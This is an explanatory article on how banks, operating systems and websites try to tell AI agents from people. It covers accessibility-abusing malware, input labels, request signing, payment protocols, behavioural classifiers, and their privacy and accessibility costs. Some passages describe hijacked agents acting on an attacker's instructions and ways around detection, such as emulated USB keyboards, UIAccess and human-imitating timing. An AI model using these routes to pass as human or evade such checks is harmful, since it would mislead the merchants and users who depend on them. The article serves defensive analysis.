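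Newer malware has started to look more like an agent. In September, *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) described RatHat, which uses AI to find its way around an infected phone. RatHat also steals screen-lock PINs, which phones often accept in place of a fingerprint. *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control* (Coker, 2026), published the same month, described another program that abuses the accessibility permission.

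It's hard to say how common such attacks are. The security company Kaspersky publishes the most regular figures, but they cover all Android banking malware, including programs that don't use accessibility services. Its *Mobile malware evolution in 2025* reports 255,090 new installation files for the year, several times as many as in earlier years, and a 1.5-fold increase in attacks. There were another 162,275 new files in the first quarter of 2026 (*IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Mobile statistics*), but the number fell to 93,574 in the second (*IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics*).

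The first half of 2026 therefore produced slightly more new files than the whole of 2025, despite the fall. But the number of files doesn't measure how many people were attacked, because criminals generate many versions of the same program to avoid detection. One family, Creduz, made up a growing share of the files but attacked few people. The share of attacked users who encountered banking malware also fell in the second quarter, but Kaspersky attributes part of that drop to reclassification, because some of the malware now arrives inside another program and is counted as a different type.

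### What Google and the banks did about it

Google has mostly tried to keep the accessibility permission away from apps that shouldn't have it. Since 2021, it has required developers on its Play store to declare their use of accessibility services, and to tell users prominently if the app isn't a tool for people with disabilities. Android also restricts some settings for newly installed apps until the user lifts the restriction. Google blocks users from granting the permission during phone calls with people who aren't in their contacts, because scammers often talk victims through the steps.

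Android 17 goes furthest, though only for users who turn on the stricter Advanced Protection mode. Google announced in *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) that this mode removes accessibility access from every app not labeled as an accessibility tool. Only screen readers, switch-based input systems, voice input tools and Braille programs qualify, according to The Hacker News (2026).

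Google's other measures deal with malware that is already on the phone. Android now hides texted login codes from most apps for three hours, by which time the codes have normally expired. It also warns users about apps that behave suspiciously, such as one that hides its icon and then starts in the background, or one that forwards texts to another number.

Singapore's large retail banks updated their apps in September 2023 so that when an app detects malware on the phone, it can refuse to open or the bank can call the customer. Hong Kong's banks introduced a similar restriction in February 2024. That month, ten banking apps there had ways to detect abuse of accessibility services, according to KPMG (2024).

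The Hong Kong measure seems to have worked, at least at first. *Enhancement measures for online payment card transactions* (2024), a letter from the city's banking regulator, the HKMA, reports no new cases of malware manipulating banking apps since February, compared with more than 30 in 2023. But eight months is a short period, and the criminals partly changed their methods. The letter also describes malicious apps that intercepted texted codes and let fraudsters use victims' card details.

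The regulator therefore told banks to stop texting codes by default to card customers who have the banking app. By the end of 2024, these customers were to approve online card payments on a phone registered with the bank. HKMA's *New Anti-Digital Fraud Measures* (2025) continued the policy under the slogan "Authenticate in-App". The change clearly improves protection against someone who intercepts texts, but it does less against an agent on the registered phone, because the agent can tap the approval button itself.

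### An agent that the user wants on the phone

Someone who wants an agent from a well-known company to book a train has to grant it the accessibility permission, because the agent needs to read the screen and tap on it. This user can't follow the usual advice about banking malware, which is to avoid unknown apps and refuse that permission, though the same request from a video app would be a warning sign.

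Warnings based on behavior don't work well for agents either. Malware hides its icon, covers the screen and deletes messages because its victim would otherwise remove it. A legitimate agent has no reason to do any of this, and neither does a hijacked one, because the user already expects it to open apps and press buttons. The installed program doesn't have to change for the agent to start following an attacker's instructions.

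Blocking all accessibility access would stop any agent that depends on it, hijacked or not. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that automation tools and custom home screens lose functions in Advanced Protection for the same reason. The restriction may not affect an agent that the phone's maker builds into the system, because such an agent doesn't necessarily use the accessibility services.

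Google's assistant Gemini can operate certain Android apps in the background while the user watches its progress or does something else. Google (2026) announced that users can take over at any time and that Gemini is designed to alert them before sensitive tasks such as purchases. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, also from Google, advises against using the feature for anything involving sensitive information, and advises users to take control and enter any required login or payment details themselves.

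That division of labor is reasonable and would keep the second factor under human control. But an alert helps only if the agent recognizes the task as sensitive, and a hijacked agent may not. An operating system limit that kept Gemini out of banking and authenticator apps would be more reliable than advice on a help page.

An agent on a laptop may never be asked for a second factor. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of the extension's early test version, points out that the extension works inside whatever accounts the user is already logged in to. As with a passkey login, one approval can cover everything the agent does afterwards. A bank avoids this problem if it asks for a new approval for each transfer, provided the approval isn't in a window the agent can reach.

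As agents spread, banks that lock their apps when they find suspicious software will have to decide how to treat them. Blocking every app with broad control of the screen would lock out customers who use an agent, and perhaps some who rely on voice control. If banks exempt well-known agents, a hijacked one will get through. To let an agent check a balance but require a person to approve a transfer, the bank's app would have to distinguish the agent's taps from the person's, which it usually can't do at present.

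## Labels and declarations that mark input as synthetic

A bank's app could tell an agent's taps from a person's if the operating system labeled them, or if the agent identified itself. Windows and Android already label some of the input that software creates, and several AI companies sign the requests their agents send to websites. But an agent can avoid the labels by sending its input another way, and signing is voluntary. The labels also mark input from disabled people who use software to click and type.

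### What each operating system records

Windows marks keystrokes that a program has injected. A program can install a hook, a function that Windows calls for each keystroke before passing it on. The hook receives a record that includes a set of flags. According to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, Windows adds 16 to the flags if any program injected the keystroke, and another 2 if that program ran at a lower integrity level. An ordinary key press on a physical keyboard therefore gives 0, and the same press injected by an agent gives 16 or 18.

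An application can also look up the source of the input it is handling. Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID enumeration (winuser.h)* lists four possible values: hardware, injected, system and unavailable. The "hardware" value also covers input injected by programs with the UIAccess privilege, which Windows offers mainly to assistive software such as on-screen keyboards. The application may therefore be unable to distinguish typing on an on-screen keyboard from typing on a physical one. The hook's flag covers injection by any program, so the two records may differ for the same keystroke.

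macOS can be more specific. Apple's event interface has a field for the ID of the process that created an event, and a program can read it if the user has allowed that program to monitor input. Linux records less. An input event from its kernel consists of a time, a type, a code and a value, with no field for where it came from.

On Android, the app that receives a touch can read its label. Vishniakou's *Add FLAG_IS_ACCESSIBILITY_EVENT to KeyEvent and MotionEvent* describes a change to the system's source code that lets apps distinguish three kinds of event. Injected events have the device number −1, events that an accessibility service created or changed have the flag 0x800, and hardware events have neither. If an accessibility service passes on a person's touch unchanged, the app sees it as a hardware event, which seems fair because a person made it.

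Web pages receive none of these labels. The isTrusted property only distinguishes events created by a page's script from events generated by the browser. The table compares what each layer receives.

| Source of the press | Windows source record | Android | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finger on a physical device | Hardware | No label | Trusted event |
| An ordinary program, through the operating system | Injected | Device number −1 or accessibility flag | Trusted event |
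| An assistive program | Hardware, if it has UIAccess | Accessibility flag | Trusted event |
| A gadget that imitates a keyboard | Hardware | No label | Trusted event |
| The browser's automation interface | Nothing to label | Nothing to label | Trusted event |
| The page's own script | Nothing to label | Nothing to label | Untrusted event |

### Input that bypasses the label

An operating system labels synthesized input at the interface where programs submit it. A click without a label didn't come through that interface, but software may still have produced it. Input sent through the browser's automation interface starts inside the browser, so the operating system never handles it. Input from emulated hardware does reach the operating system, but it enters below the point where the system adds labels.

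If an agent controls a USB gadget that presents itself as a keyboard, Windows reports the gadget's keystrokes as hardware input. The Android Open Source Project (2010) likewise counts a "directly attached input device" as a trusted source. Levin (2015) says more generally that Android can't distinguish events written at the device level from those of the real driver.

Keyboards that signed their keystrokes would help, but every keyboard in use today would fail the check. A small motor could also press the keys on a signing keyboard.

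Android can protect a label after adding it. Each event carries a 32-byte code, and an app can ask the system to confirm that parts of the event are authentic. For a given flag, the system returns yes, no, or null if it couldn't check, according to Google's *VerifiedMotionEvent*. This guards against software that changes an event on its way to the app, but not against an event that was false when it entered the system.

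### People who need software to click for them

Suppose the person buying the ticket to York can reliably move only their head. A program highlights the buttons on the page one after another. When it reaches "Pay", the person presses a switch beside their head, and the program clicks the button. The click is synthesized input, even though the person is present and paying attention, and has decided to buy the ticket. It is much better evidence of consent than a careless finger tap, but an operating system may give it the same label as an agent's click.

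Voice control produces synthetic clicks, and a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud for blind people, may activate a button for a user who has heard its name. If a rail company rejected all synthetic input, customers who rely on these tools couldn't buy tickets on its website. In the European Union, the company could also be breaking the European Accessibility Act, which has applied to online shops, consumer banking and passenger transport websites since June 2025.

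This exclusion already happens on a small scale. Many pages ignored clicks from Daniel's extension because the clicks were untrusted, which Daniel said made extensions for alternative input "almost unfeasible to develop". Another developer in the thread, Billy Bradley, argued that an extension is part of the user's browser, so its events should count as trusted. Bradley had a point that the extension works for the user, but a browser that trusted events from every extension would also have trusted the clicks that one forged on claude.ai.

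A browser could in principle pass the operating system's label to web pages and let each site decide how to respond. But every site could then learn which visitors might be disabled, and under the W3C's design principles, web standards should not reveal the use of assistive technology. Requiring an extra check only for labeled input would be less drastic than banning it, but would still give the most work to people who already find websites hard to use.

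Windows reports input from UIAccess programs as hardware input. This largely protects disabled users from applications that reject injected input, but it also means that an agent with the same privilege would look like a physical keyboard.

### Which Android apps count as accessibility tools

Android separates accessibility tools, which exist to help disabled people, from other apps that use the same accessibility services. In late 2017, Google told developers to stop using these services for anything except helping disabled people, or have their apps removed from the Play Store. Google quietly backed down after developers objected, according to Esper, which sells software for managing devices.

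Google now allows other uses of the AccessibilityService API but gives more access to apps that declare themselves accessibility tools with a setting called isAccessibilityTool. For approval, the developer has to name the disabilities the app serves and its target users, and send a video of the app in use. According to Google Play's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, helping disabled people must be the app's primary purpose. Password managers and automation tools don't qualify, and neither does a general voice assistant, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments.

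Since January 28, 2026, the policy has also barred most apps from using these services to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app can still follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as turning on silent mode at 10 p.m. Google says autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. So a general-purpose agent that books train tickets through the accessibility permission seems to break the Play store's rules. The user would have to get it outside the store, or use an agent such as Gemini that can operate apps in another way.

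Since Android 16, apps have been able to mark a screen as sensitive with a setting called accessibilityDataSensitive. Accessibility services that aren't declared tools then can't read the screen or press its buttons. Google recommends the setting for login and payment screens, and quotes an engineer at the financial company Revolut who welcomed it as a replacement for Revolut's own defenses.

The restriction depends on a second label, the flag 0x1000. Comments in the e Foundation's copy of the source code explain that Android's developers added it so that input from declared tools could reach every part of an app. Norman's *Merge "Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views." into main* added the check that uses this flag. Android discards a gesture from an accessibility service if the gesture lacks the flag and its target is marked as sensitive.

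This is the best use of input labels so far. It stops many unwanted taps on a payment screen while letting a blind customer's screen reader through, and the bank doesn't have to learn anything about the customer. But it works only inside Android apps, so the rail company's website can't use it. It also doesn't cover agents that send input without accessibility services.

The restriction also depends on honest declarations, because the check on the phone reads only what the service has declared about itself. Google says that the Play store will reject false declarations and that Play Protect, its malware scanner, will block apps that make them on users' phones. A phone without Google's services would need another way to verify the declaration.

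Android 17's Advanced Protection mode uses the same distinction and admits only verified tools, according to Lee (2026), in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*. Google therefore decides which apps qualify, and it assesses the app rather than the person using it. Someone with a severe tremor might find a general AI agent more useful than any specialist tool because it spares them dozens of taps, but if that agent uses accessibility services, the rules treat it like any other automation app. Google also has a commercial interest, since it makes Gemini and its rules keep rival agents away from these services. The security reasons for the rules are good, but an outside body with disabled members would be a better judge of difficult cases.

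Approval as an accessibility tool doesn't show that a person is choosing each tap. The ban on autonomous action exempts verified tools if the autonomy serves their core purpose, so a tool for blind users could include an AI agent that plans and carries out a whole booking. The agent's taps would have the flag that opens sensitive screens, even if an attacker had hijacked the agent.

### How an agent signs its requests

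Agents can also identify themselves. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which is dated September 1. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. If an agent used the standard to search for trains to York, the process would be:

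1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request to the rail company's server.
3. The agent uses the private key to sign the rail company's domain name, the address of the public key, and a few details such as when the signature expires.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
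5. The server fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
6. The server decides whether to answer, slow down or refuse the request.

In the notation used for passkeys, the simplest signature is roughly:

signature = Sign(private key, site's domain ‖ key address ‖ creation time ‖ expiry time ‖ key ID ‖ tag)

The tag identifies this as a Web Bot Auth signature. The signature doesn't cover what the agent is asking for, so anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. For example, someone could copy the signature from a timetable search and use it to order a ticket. The signature in the draft's sample request expires after 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours.

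The draft recommends a 24-hour limit and suggests that agents also sign the page address and the type of request. Signing the contents is optional, because most automated requests only fetch pages. That makes sense for a search engine, but a rail company should require signed contents for purchases, where the contents include what the agent is buying.

Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus were signing their requests, and that Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai supported the standard. Fingerprint sells tools for identifying website visitors, so it benefits from interest in the standard, but its list names companies that have already adopted it.

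Signing is easiest for agents that run in the cloud, because the operator can keep the private key on its own servers. On a user's laptop, malware might be able to steal the key and sign its own requests. If the agent clicks through the operating system, an ordinary browser prepares the request and doesn't detect that an agent is clicking. The rail company will therefore probably receive no signature when the agent on the laptop presses "Pay".

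### Signed and unsigned requests

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the published address signed the covered data. This lets the rail company recognize the same operator next week and set rules for it. A signature is also much harder to fake than the name that a browser or bot normally sends with each request.

Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. The draft also leaves out the user's identity and any permission the user gave. It advises against keys that stand for individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. A hijacked agent's signature remains valid because the agent still holds the same key.

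If a key is stolen, the operator can remove it from the published list, but a website will keep accepting it until the website's copy of the list expires. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again with a new address. The draft leaves this possible because it is meant to help honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a visitor is human. Suppose agents make 100 of a site's 1,000 visits and sign 40 of them. Of the 960 unsigned visits, 60 come from agents, so the chance that an unsigned visitor is an agent is about 6%, compared with 10% for all visitors. Meunier and Major therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that a server learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. But the site's owner can't identify those 60 visits, which probably include the ones from agent operators with something to hide.

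How websites treat signed requests will affect how many agents sign. Operators have a good reason to stop signing if the rail company blocks every agent that identifies itself, but more will probably sign if it gives signed agents reliable access with sensible limits. Even then, the company couldn't assume that unsigned visitors are human, and blocking them all would turn away nearly every customer.

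### What payment networks add

Payment networks want the merchant to know about the customer's permission as well as the agent's identity. Visa's version is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Rubail Birwadker, a senior vice president at the company, described in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Visa verifies the agent's cryptographic identity.
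2. It links the agent to a customer who has proved who they are, and to a payment credential with limits on its use.
3. At checkout, the agent passes a signature to the merchant, which can include a spending limit, permitted types of merchant and the permitted time.
4. The merchant checks the signature and takes the payment.

If something goes wrong, Visa can cancel the credential without exposing the customer's card details. Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly, and both companies have worked with Cloudflare to build on Web Bot Auth.

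This is more useful to the merchant than a Web Bot Auth signature alone, because the merchant can refuse a purchase that exceeds the limits. But the limits must be fairly narrow to catch a mistake, since a €100 limit for travel would allow the €80 purchase from Loire Rail Tickets. Merchants also have extra work if each network has its own system. Birwadker called integration "a huge nightmare" for them and expects common standards to develop eventually.

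### Asking every visitor for proof

Websites could instead ask every visitor for evidence that their device and browser are genuine. In 2023, four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity to do this. A page would request a token from the browser. An attester, such as the maker of the operating system, would check the device and browser and sign the result, and the page would send the signed token to its server.

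The engineers wanted to help websites detect fake advertising views, automated accounts and cheating in games, all of which were real problems. They argued that a token could reveal less about visitors than the tracking techniques many sites already used, but the proposal met strong opposition.

Critics objected most to the power the proposal would give attesters. If banks and shops required a token, a few large companies would in effect decide which browsers and operating systems people could use. A new browser or an unusual version of Linux might be refused even if it worked perfectly. Many people also expected websites to use the tokens against ad blockers, although the proposal said that interfering with browser extensions was not a goal.

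To stop websites from depending on the tokens, the engineers considered withholding them from a small, random share of visits. A site that required a token would then turn away some ordinary customers. But this conflicted with the proposal's purpose, because a fraudster without a token could claim to be one of those customers.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed Google's plan, saying it would harm the openness of the web. It also warned that attempts to detect non-human traffic would probably obstruct assistive technology, automated testing and search engines, all of which use software to process pages meant for people. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

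Apple had already introduced a more limited form of attestation in 2022. Its Private Access Tokens let a website confirm that a request comes from a genuine Apple device without learning which one, mainly so that the visitor can skip a puzzle meant to stop bots. The tokens have caused less controversy, perhaps because visitors without one can still solve the puzzle.

Attestation also does little to distinguish a person from an agent on the person's own computer. The agent buying the ticket to York uses an ordinary browser on a genuine laptop, so the rail company would receive a valid token when the agent pressed "Pay". An attester could refuse to sign while any program was controlling the mouse or keyboard, but that would also block the customer who pays using a switch beside their head.

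## Telling agents from people by how they move and type

A website that receives no label or signature from a visitor can still record how the visitor moves the pointer and types. Most agents currently do both very differently from people, and researchers have trained software that tells agents from people with almost no errors in tests. These results are a poor guide to how well the software would work on a real website, where most visitors are people and it may have to classify a single tap.

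### How agents move and type

When a person moves a mouse to a button, the browser reports a stream of positions along a slightly curved path. Wang and colleagues found no such stream from any of their seven agents. Each agent's pointer jumped straight to the button, and the browser reported one movement, one press and one release, all at the same spot. The agents also scrolled in jumps, while the 56 students who did the same tasks generally scrolled for longer and less regularly.

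Typing provides two useful measurements. The hold time runs from pressing a key to releasing it, and the gap runs from releasing one key to pressing the next. These are the averages for the agents that typed key by key, in milliseconds:

| Who typed | Gap between keys | Hold time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
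| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |

The variation in hold times matters as well as the average. A hold time of 53 milliseconds would be unremarkable for a quick typist, but Manus's hold times had a standard deviation of only half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students. The students also often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

The position of deletions in the typing sequence may be a better clue to an agent than their number. The delete key made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students used it about as often. But Manus pressed it before starting to fill in a field, probably to clear it, and Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed something similar.

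Pasted text was the most important behavioral feature when the researchers combined behavior with browser details. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet all pasted text into fields. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, when its browser reported it was running on a Mac. Pasting is a riskier clue on a real website, because plenty of people paste passwords and card numbers.

### How a classifier learns the difference

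Researchers start with recordings they know came from either a person or an agent. They turn each recording into a list of numbers, called features, such as the average hold time or the number of deletions. FP-Agent, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses 50 behavioral features. Researchers then train a classifier, a program that finds rules linking the features to the labels "human" and "agent".

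FP-Agent's classifier consists of many small decision trees. One tree might check whether the average time between keystrokes is under 40 milliseconds, and then whether the pointer moved before the click. Training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then test the classifier on recordings they kept out of the training.

Most of the results use three scores:

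- **Precision** = agent sessions flagged ÷ all sessions flagged
- **Recall** = agent sessions flagged ÷ all agent sessions
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the classifier flags people, and recall falls when it misses agents. F1 is close to 1 only if both are. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) shows why recall isn't enough. A classifier using just one of the paper's features had perfect recall, but only because it flagged every session. Agents made up a third of the sessions, so its precision was 0.33 and its F1 would be 0.50.

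### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues ran each agent 1,000 times, divided among the flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks, and collected 546 runs from the students. They trained FP-Agent on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The classifier chose among eight labels, one for each agent and one for people. It reached an F1 score of 0.9994 using behavior alone.

The score fell sharply when the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. A rail company would face this problem whenever it redesigned its booking page. In some of its errors, the classifier may have mistaken one agent for another, which wouldn't hurt a human customer, but the scores don't show how many errors were of this kind.

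Adding details of the browser and computer, such as the screen size and fonts, raised all three scores above 0.93. But the researchers ran the local agents on a few test machines, while the students used their own computers, so the classifier could partly learn to recognize the machines. The improvement may not carry over to an agent on its user's own laptop, because an agent that shares a browser with its user also shares the screen and fonts.

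For comparison, the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, so behavioral detection can find agents that voluntary signing misses. But the comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on the same seven agents.

### A perfect score on mismatched tasks

Choudhary and colleagues reported an F1 of 1.000 for agents in all 30 of their main test runs, which covered three types of classifier and ten random splits of the data. Their agent data came from 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through the automation library Playwright to carry out ten tasks, such as filling in a form and reading Wikipedia. Their human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They also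 simulated conventional bots as a third class.

The people's CAPTCHA sessions involved only the mouse, while many of the agent's tasks required typing or scrolling. A classifier could have scored well by learning that anyone who types is an agent, a rule that would be useless on a real website. A difference like this, which offers another explanation for a result, is called a confound.

The researchers looked for it with an ablation, an experiment that removes some of the input to see whether the result depends on it. They first removed the features connected with typing, scrolling and pauses between actions, and then the yes-or-no features, such as whether the pointer made tiny movements while at rest. This left nine measurements of pointer movement, clicks and timing, and the F1 for agents stayed at 1.000.

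The ablation rules out the simplest explanation, but part of the confound remains. One of the nine measurements was the number of mouse events per second, which also depends on the task. People solving CAPTCHAs produced about 15 a second on average, whereas someone reading a Wikipedia article might not touch the mouse for a minute. The recording methods also differed. Some of the CAPTCHA data consisted of mouse positions sampled at a fixed rate, so the researchers had to reconstruct the clicks, whereas they recorded the agent's browser events directly.

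Choosing different features can't fully solve this when all the human data come from one source and all the agent data from another. The researchers call for human data from matching tasks. FP-Agent's results make it more likely that the basic difference is real, because its students and agents did the same tasks and the agents still produced almost no pointer movement. The perfect score is much weaker evidence of that difference.

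Choudhary and colleagues also found that detectors built for conventional bots may miss agents. They trained four classifiers to tell people from bots, then tested them on agents. One classified 39.1% of the agents as human, while another classified none as human. The researchers argue that this result doesn't depend on their simulated bots. That seems wrong, because the classifiers were trained on those bots, and more realistic ones could have led to different figures.

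The study covers only agents that work through browser automation. The agent buying the ticket to York probably sends its input through the operating system, and the researchers expect such agents to need different detection methods.

### Keystrokes from a simulated keyboard

When a USB device imitates a keyboard, the timing of its keystrokes is one of the few clues that no person is typing. In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) tested whether timing alone is enough to tell such a device from a person. They made artificial copies of 18,816 human typing sessions, keeping the keys but using several computer programs to replace the timing. The classifiers that judged the sessions used only the length of each key press and the gaps between keystrokes, not the text.

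The study reports ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen machine sample as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Given 70 keystrokes, one fairly simple classifier scored above 0.9 for every generator when its training and test data came from the same generator. Its scores rose quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes and mostly leveled off by 100. Typing a passenger's name and email address might take only 40 keystrokes.

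Classifiers often did badly on generators they hadn't seen in training, because they had mostly learned the quirks of one program. They did well when the new generator worked similarly to the one they were trained on. Training on a mixture of generators helped, but not in every case. Classifiers trained on the broadest mixture still scored only about 0.71 on two generators, one of which was in the mixture.

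Lotto and colleagues didn't play the artificial keystrokes through a real USB device, which might have added or hidden clues. They also didn't measure how many people a working system would wrongly flag.

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in November that released detectors which caught ordinary AI agents missed agents built to imitate people, although the timing between those agents' actions still differed from human timing. A detector's high score on today's ordinary agents is therefore weak evidence that it will catch agents built to pass as human.

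### How many people a good detector would flag

Suppose a rail company's website has one million sessions a month, 2% of them from agents. The company installs a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of human sessions. For simplicity, each session belongs to a different visitor.

| Visitor | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 19,800 | 200 | 20,000 |
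| People | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All | 29,600 | 970,400 | 1,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags 9,800 people. Of the 29,600 visitors it flags, 19,800 are agents, so its precision is about 67%, and about one in three is a person. Wrongly flagging just 1% of people produces this many errors because people outnumber agents 49 to 1.

The same detector would score much higher in a typical experiment. If half of the test sessions came from agents, its precision and F1 would both be 0.99, compared with an F1 of about 0.80 on the rail company's website.

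To reach 99% precision with the same recall, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, or one person in 4,900. FP-Agent's test set, with only about 110 human runs, is too small to confirm a rate that low. By a common rule of thumb, a classifier that made no mistakes in 110 independent tries could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. The students' runs also weren't fully independent, because each student did several.

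The harm these errors do depends on how the company treats flagged visitors. Asking for one more confirmation would delay 9,800 people by a few seconds, but blocking them would make some of them miss their trains.

### A session and a single tap

Detecting an undisclosed agent over a whole session is much easier than deciding whether one tap was human, because weak clues add up. In a simplified example, 2% of visitors are agents, and agents are twice as likely as people to perform a certain kind of action. One such action raises the chance that a visitor is an agent to only about 4%. Ten raise it to about 95%, if the actions are independent of one another.

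Collecting enough clues takes time. Wang and colleagues tested FP-Agent on recordings cut to lengths between five seconds and three minutes. When it used behavior alone, its score kept improving until about the three-minute mark. By then, most of the agents had finished the task, so the most reliable verdict could come after an agent has already made a payment.

A human-presence check usually has to judge a single press. A tap on a touchscreen has no path, so it provides little more than a position, a duration and the time since the last action. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that human taps lasted about 50 to 100 milliseconds, while taps from unmodified phone agents lasted almost no time. In social media apps, a rule based only on tap duration was right 99.8% of the time.

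This is an impressive result for such a simple rule, but the rule uses only the length of a tap, and the software that creates an agent's tap also sets its length. So while a very short tap is good evidence of software, a tap of normal length isn't good evidence that a finger touched the screen.

Zhu and colleagues also found long pauses between the agents' actions while their models computed the next step. One agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds and another for 50 to 80. A person who stops to find their bank card may pause just as long, so a single pause is weak evidence that the user is an agent.

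A more elaborate gesture provides more data. In *BeCAPTCHA*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) studied whether a single drag across a phone's screen could separate people from bots. They combined the drag's length, direction and speed with readings from the phone's accelerometer, which records how the phone moves in the hand. They compared computer-generated drags with human ones from a database of 600 people, who used their own phones without supervision. They considered the approach promising, but it requires a drag on a device with a motion sensor, so it can't be used to check a click on "Pay" on a laptop.

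A person and an agent can also share a session. A user might type in the destination, let the agent choose a train and then take over to pay. The label "agent" would fit most of that session but not the payment. Lotto and colleagues' data don't include switches between human and injected typing, so their results don't show how quickly a classifier would detect one.

### Privacy and unusual movement

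The rail company has to record how all its visitors move and type, including the 98% who are people, to find the 2% that are agents. In *Balancing Security and Privacy*, Martínez Llamas, Vranckaert and colleagues (2025) warn that people's typing and mouse habits can identify them across different websites. They conclude that all the data a bot detector collects may be personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

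A company would usually justify recording how people move and type by its legitimate interest in security. That justification covers only what is necessary for security, so the company couldn't reuse the data to profile customers for unrelated purposes. The company might also need consent if the data count as biometric.

The recordings can also reveal a customer's health. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson’s disease* (2016) used how long people held down each key during ordinary typing to distinguish 42 people with early Parkinson's from 43 without it, with an AUC of 0.81. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* combined cursor movements with search histories to find people whose searches suggested a Parkinson's diagnosis. The method identified 94.2% of them at a false-positive rate of 20%, but only 42.0% at a rate of 1%.

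A website therefore couldn't reliably diagnose its visitors, but it could collect hints about their health that they never meant to share. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* suggests using such data for screening services that people choose to join, but someone buying a train ticket hasn't chosen to be screened.

Illness can also make a person's input less typical. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, analyzed the typing of 73 people with Parkinson's. Each step up in self-reported impact, from mild to medium to severe, went with about 32% more day-to-day variation in hold time. This suggests that a few recordings of healthy young typists are a poor standard for everyone else, although a detector wouldn't necessarily mistake people with Parkinson's for agents, whose typing tends to be unusually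 regular.

The risk of being mistaken for an agent is probably greater for people who use assistive technology. Their input can look a lot like an agent's, since dictation can insert a whole sentence at once and a switch can activate a button without any pointer movement. None of the three detection studies reports an error rate for disabled people. FP-Agent's human data came entirely from undergraduates, and Lotto and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover every accessibility tool.

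A detector could therefore have an average false-positive rate of 1% but a much higher rate for a small group, whose members might trigger it on every visit. Martínez Llamas and colleagues note that false positives can lead a company to suspend someone's account or report them to the authorities. Older tests have a similar problem. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* explains that CAPTCHAs often keep out people with disabilities as well as computers, and that some newer puzzle-free checks expose a lot of data about the user.

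### When "agent" is the right answer

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show the rail company whether the user wanted a purchase. An agent can produce the same pointer jumps and typing whether it is buying the ticket to York or adding an attacker's gift card.

Choudhary and colleagues expected an agent's thinking to show up as pauses between bursts of action, and included several features to measure this. Even without those features, their classifier caught every agent. They concluded that it was detecting the automation tools, not the model's reasoning. Those tools deliver a click the same way whether the user or an attacker is behind it.

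A verdict of "human" is similarly incomplete, since a person may press a button because a hijacked agent recommended it. To distinguish the ticket purchase from the gift card purchase, the company would need a record of what the user asked the agent to buy.

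## Whether an agent's gesture can count as its user's consent

The rail company receives the agent's press on "Pay", but not the request that the user typed before going to make lunch. If the user did ask for the ticket, there is a good argument that the press counts as their consent, even though they were nowhere near the laptop:

1. A person can consent to something through a delegate.
2. The user delegated this task to the agent.
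3. The press falls within the task.
4. So the press expresses the user's consent.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The table shows how the premises apply to four presses an agent might make while buying the ticket to York, which the user expects to cost about £40.

| What the agent presses | Can a delegate do this? | Did the user delegate a task? | Is the press within the task? |
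|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" for the ticket, at £40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
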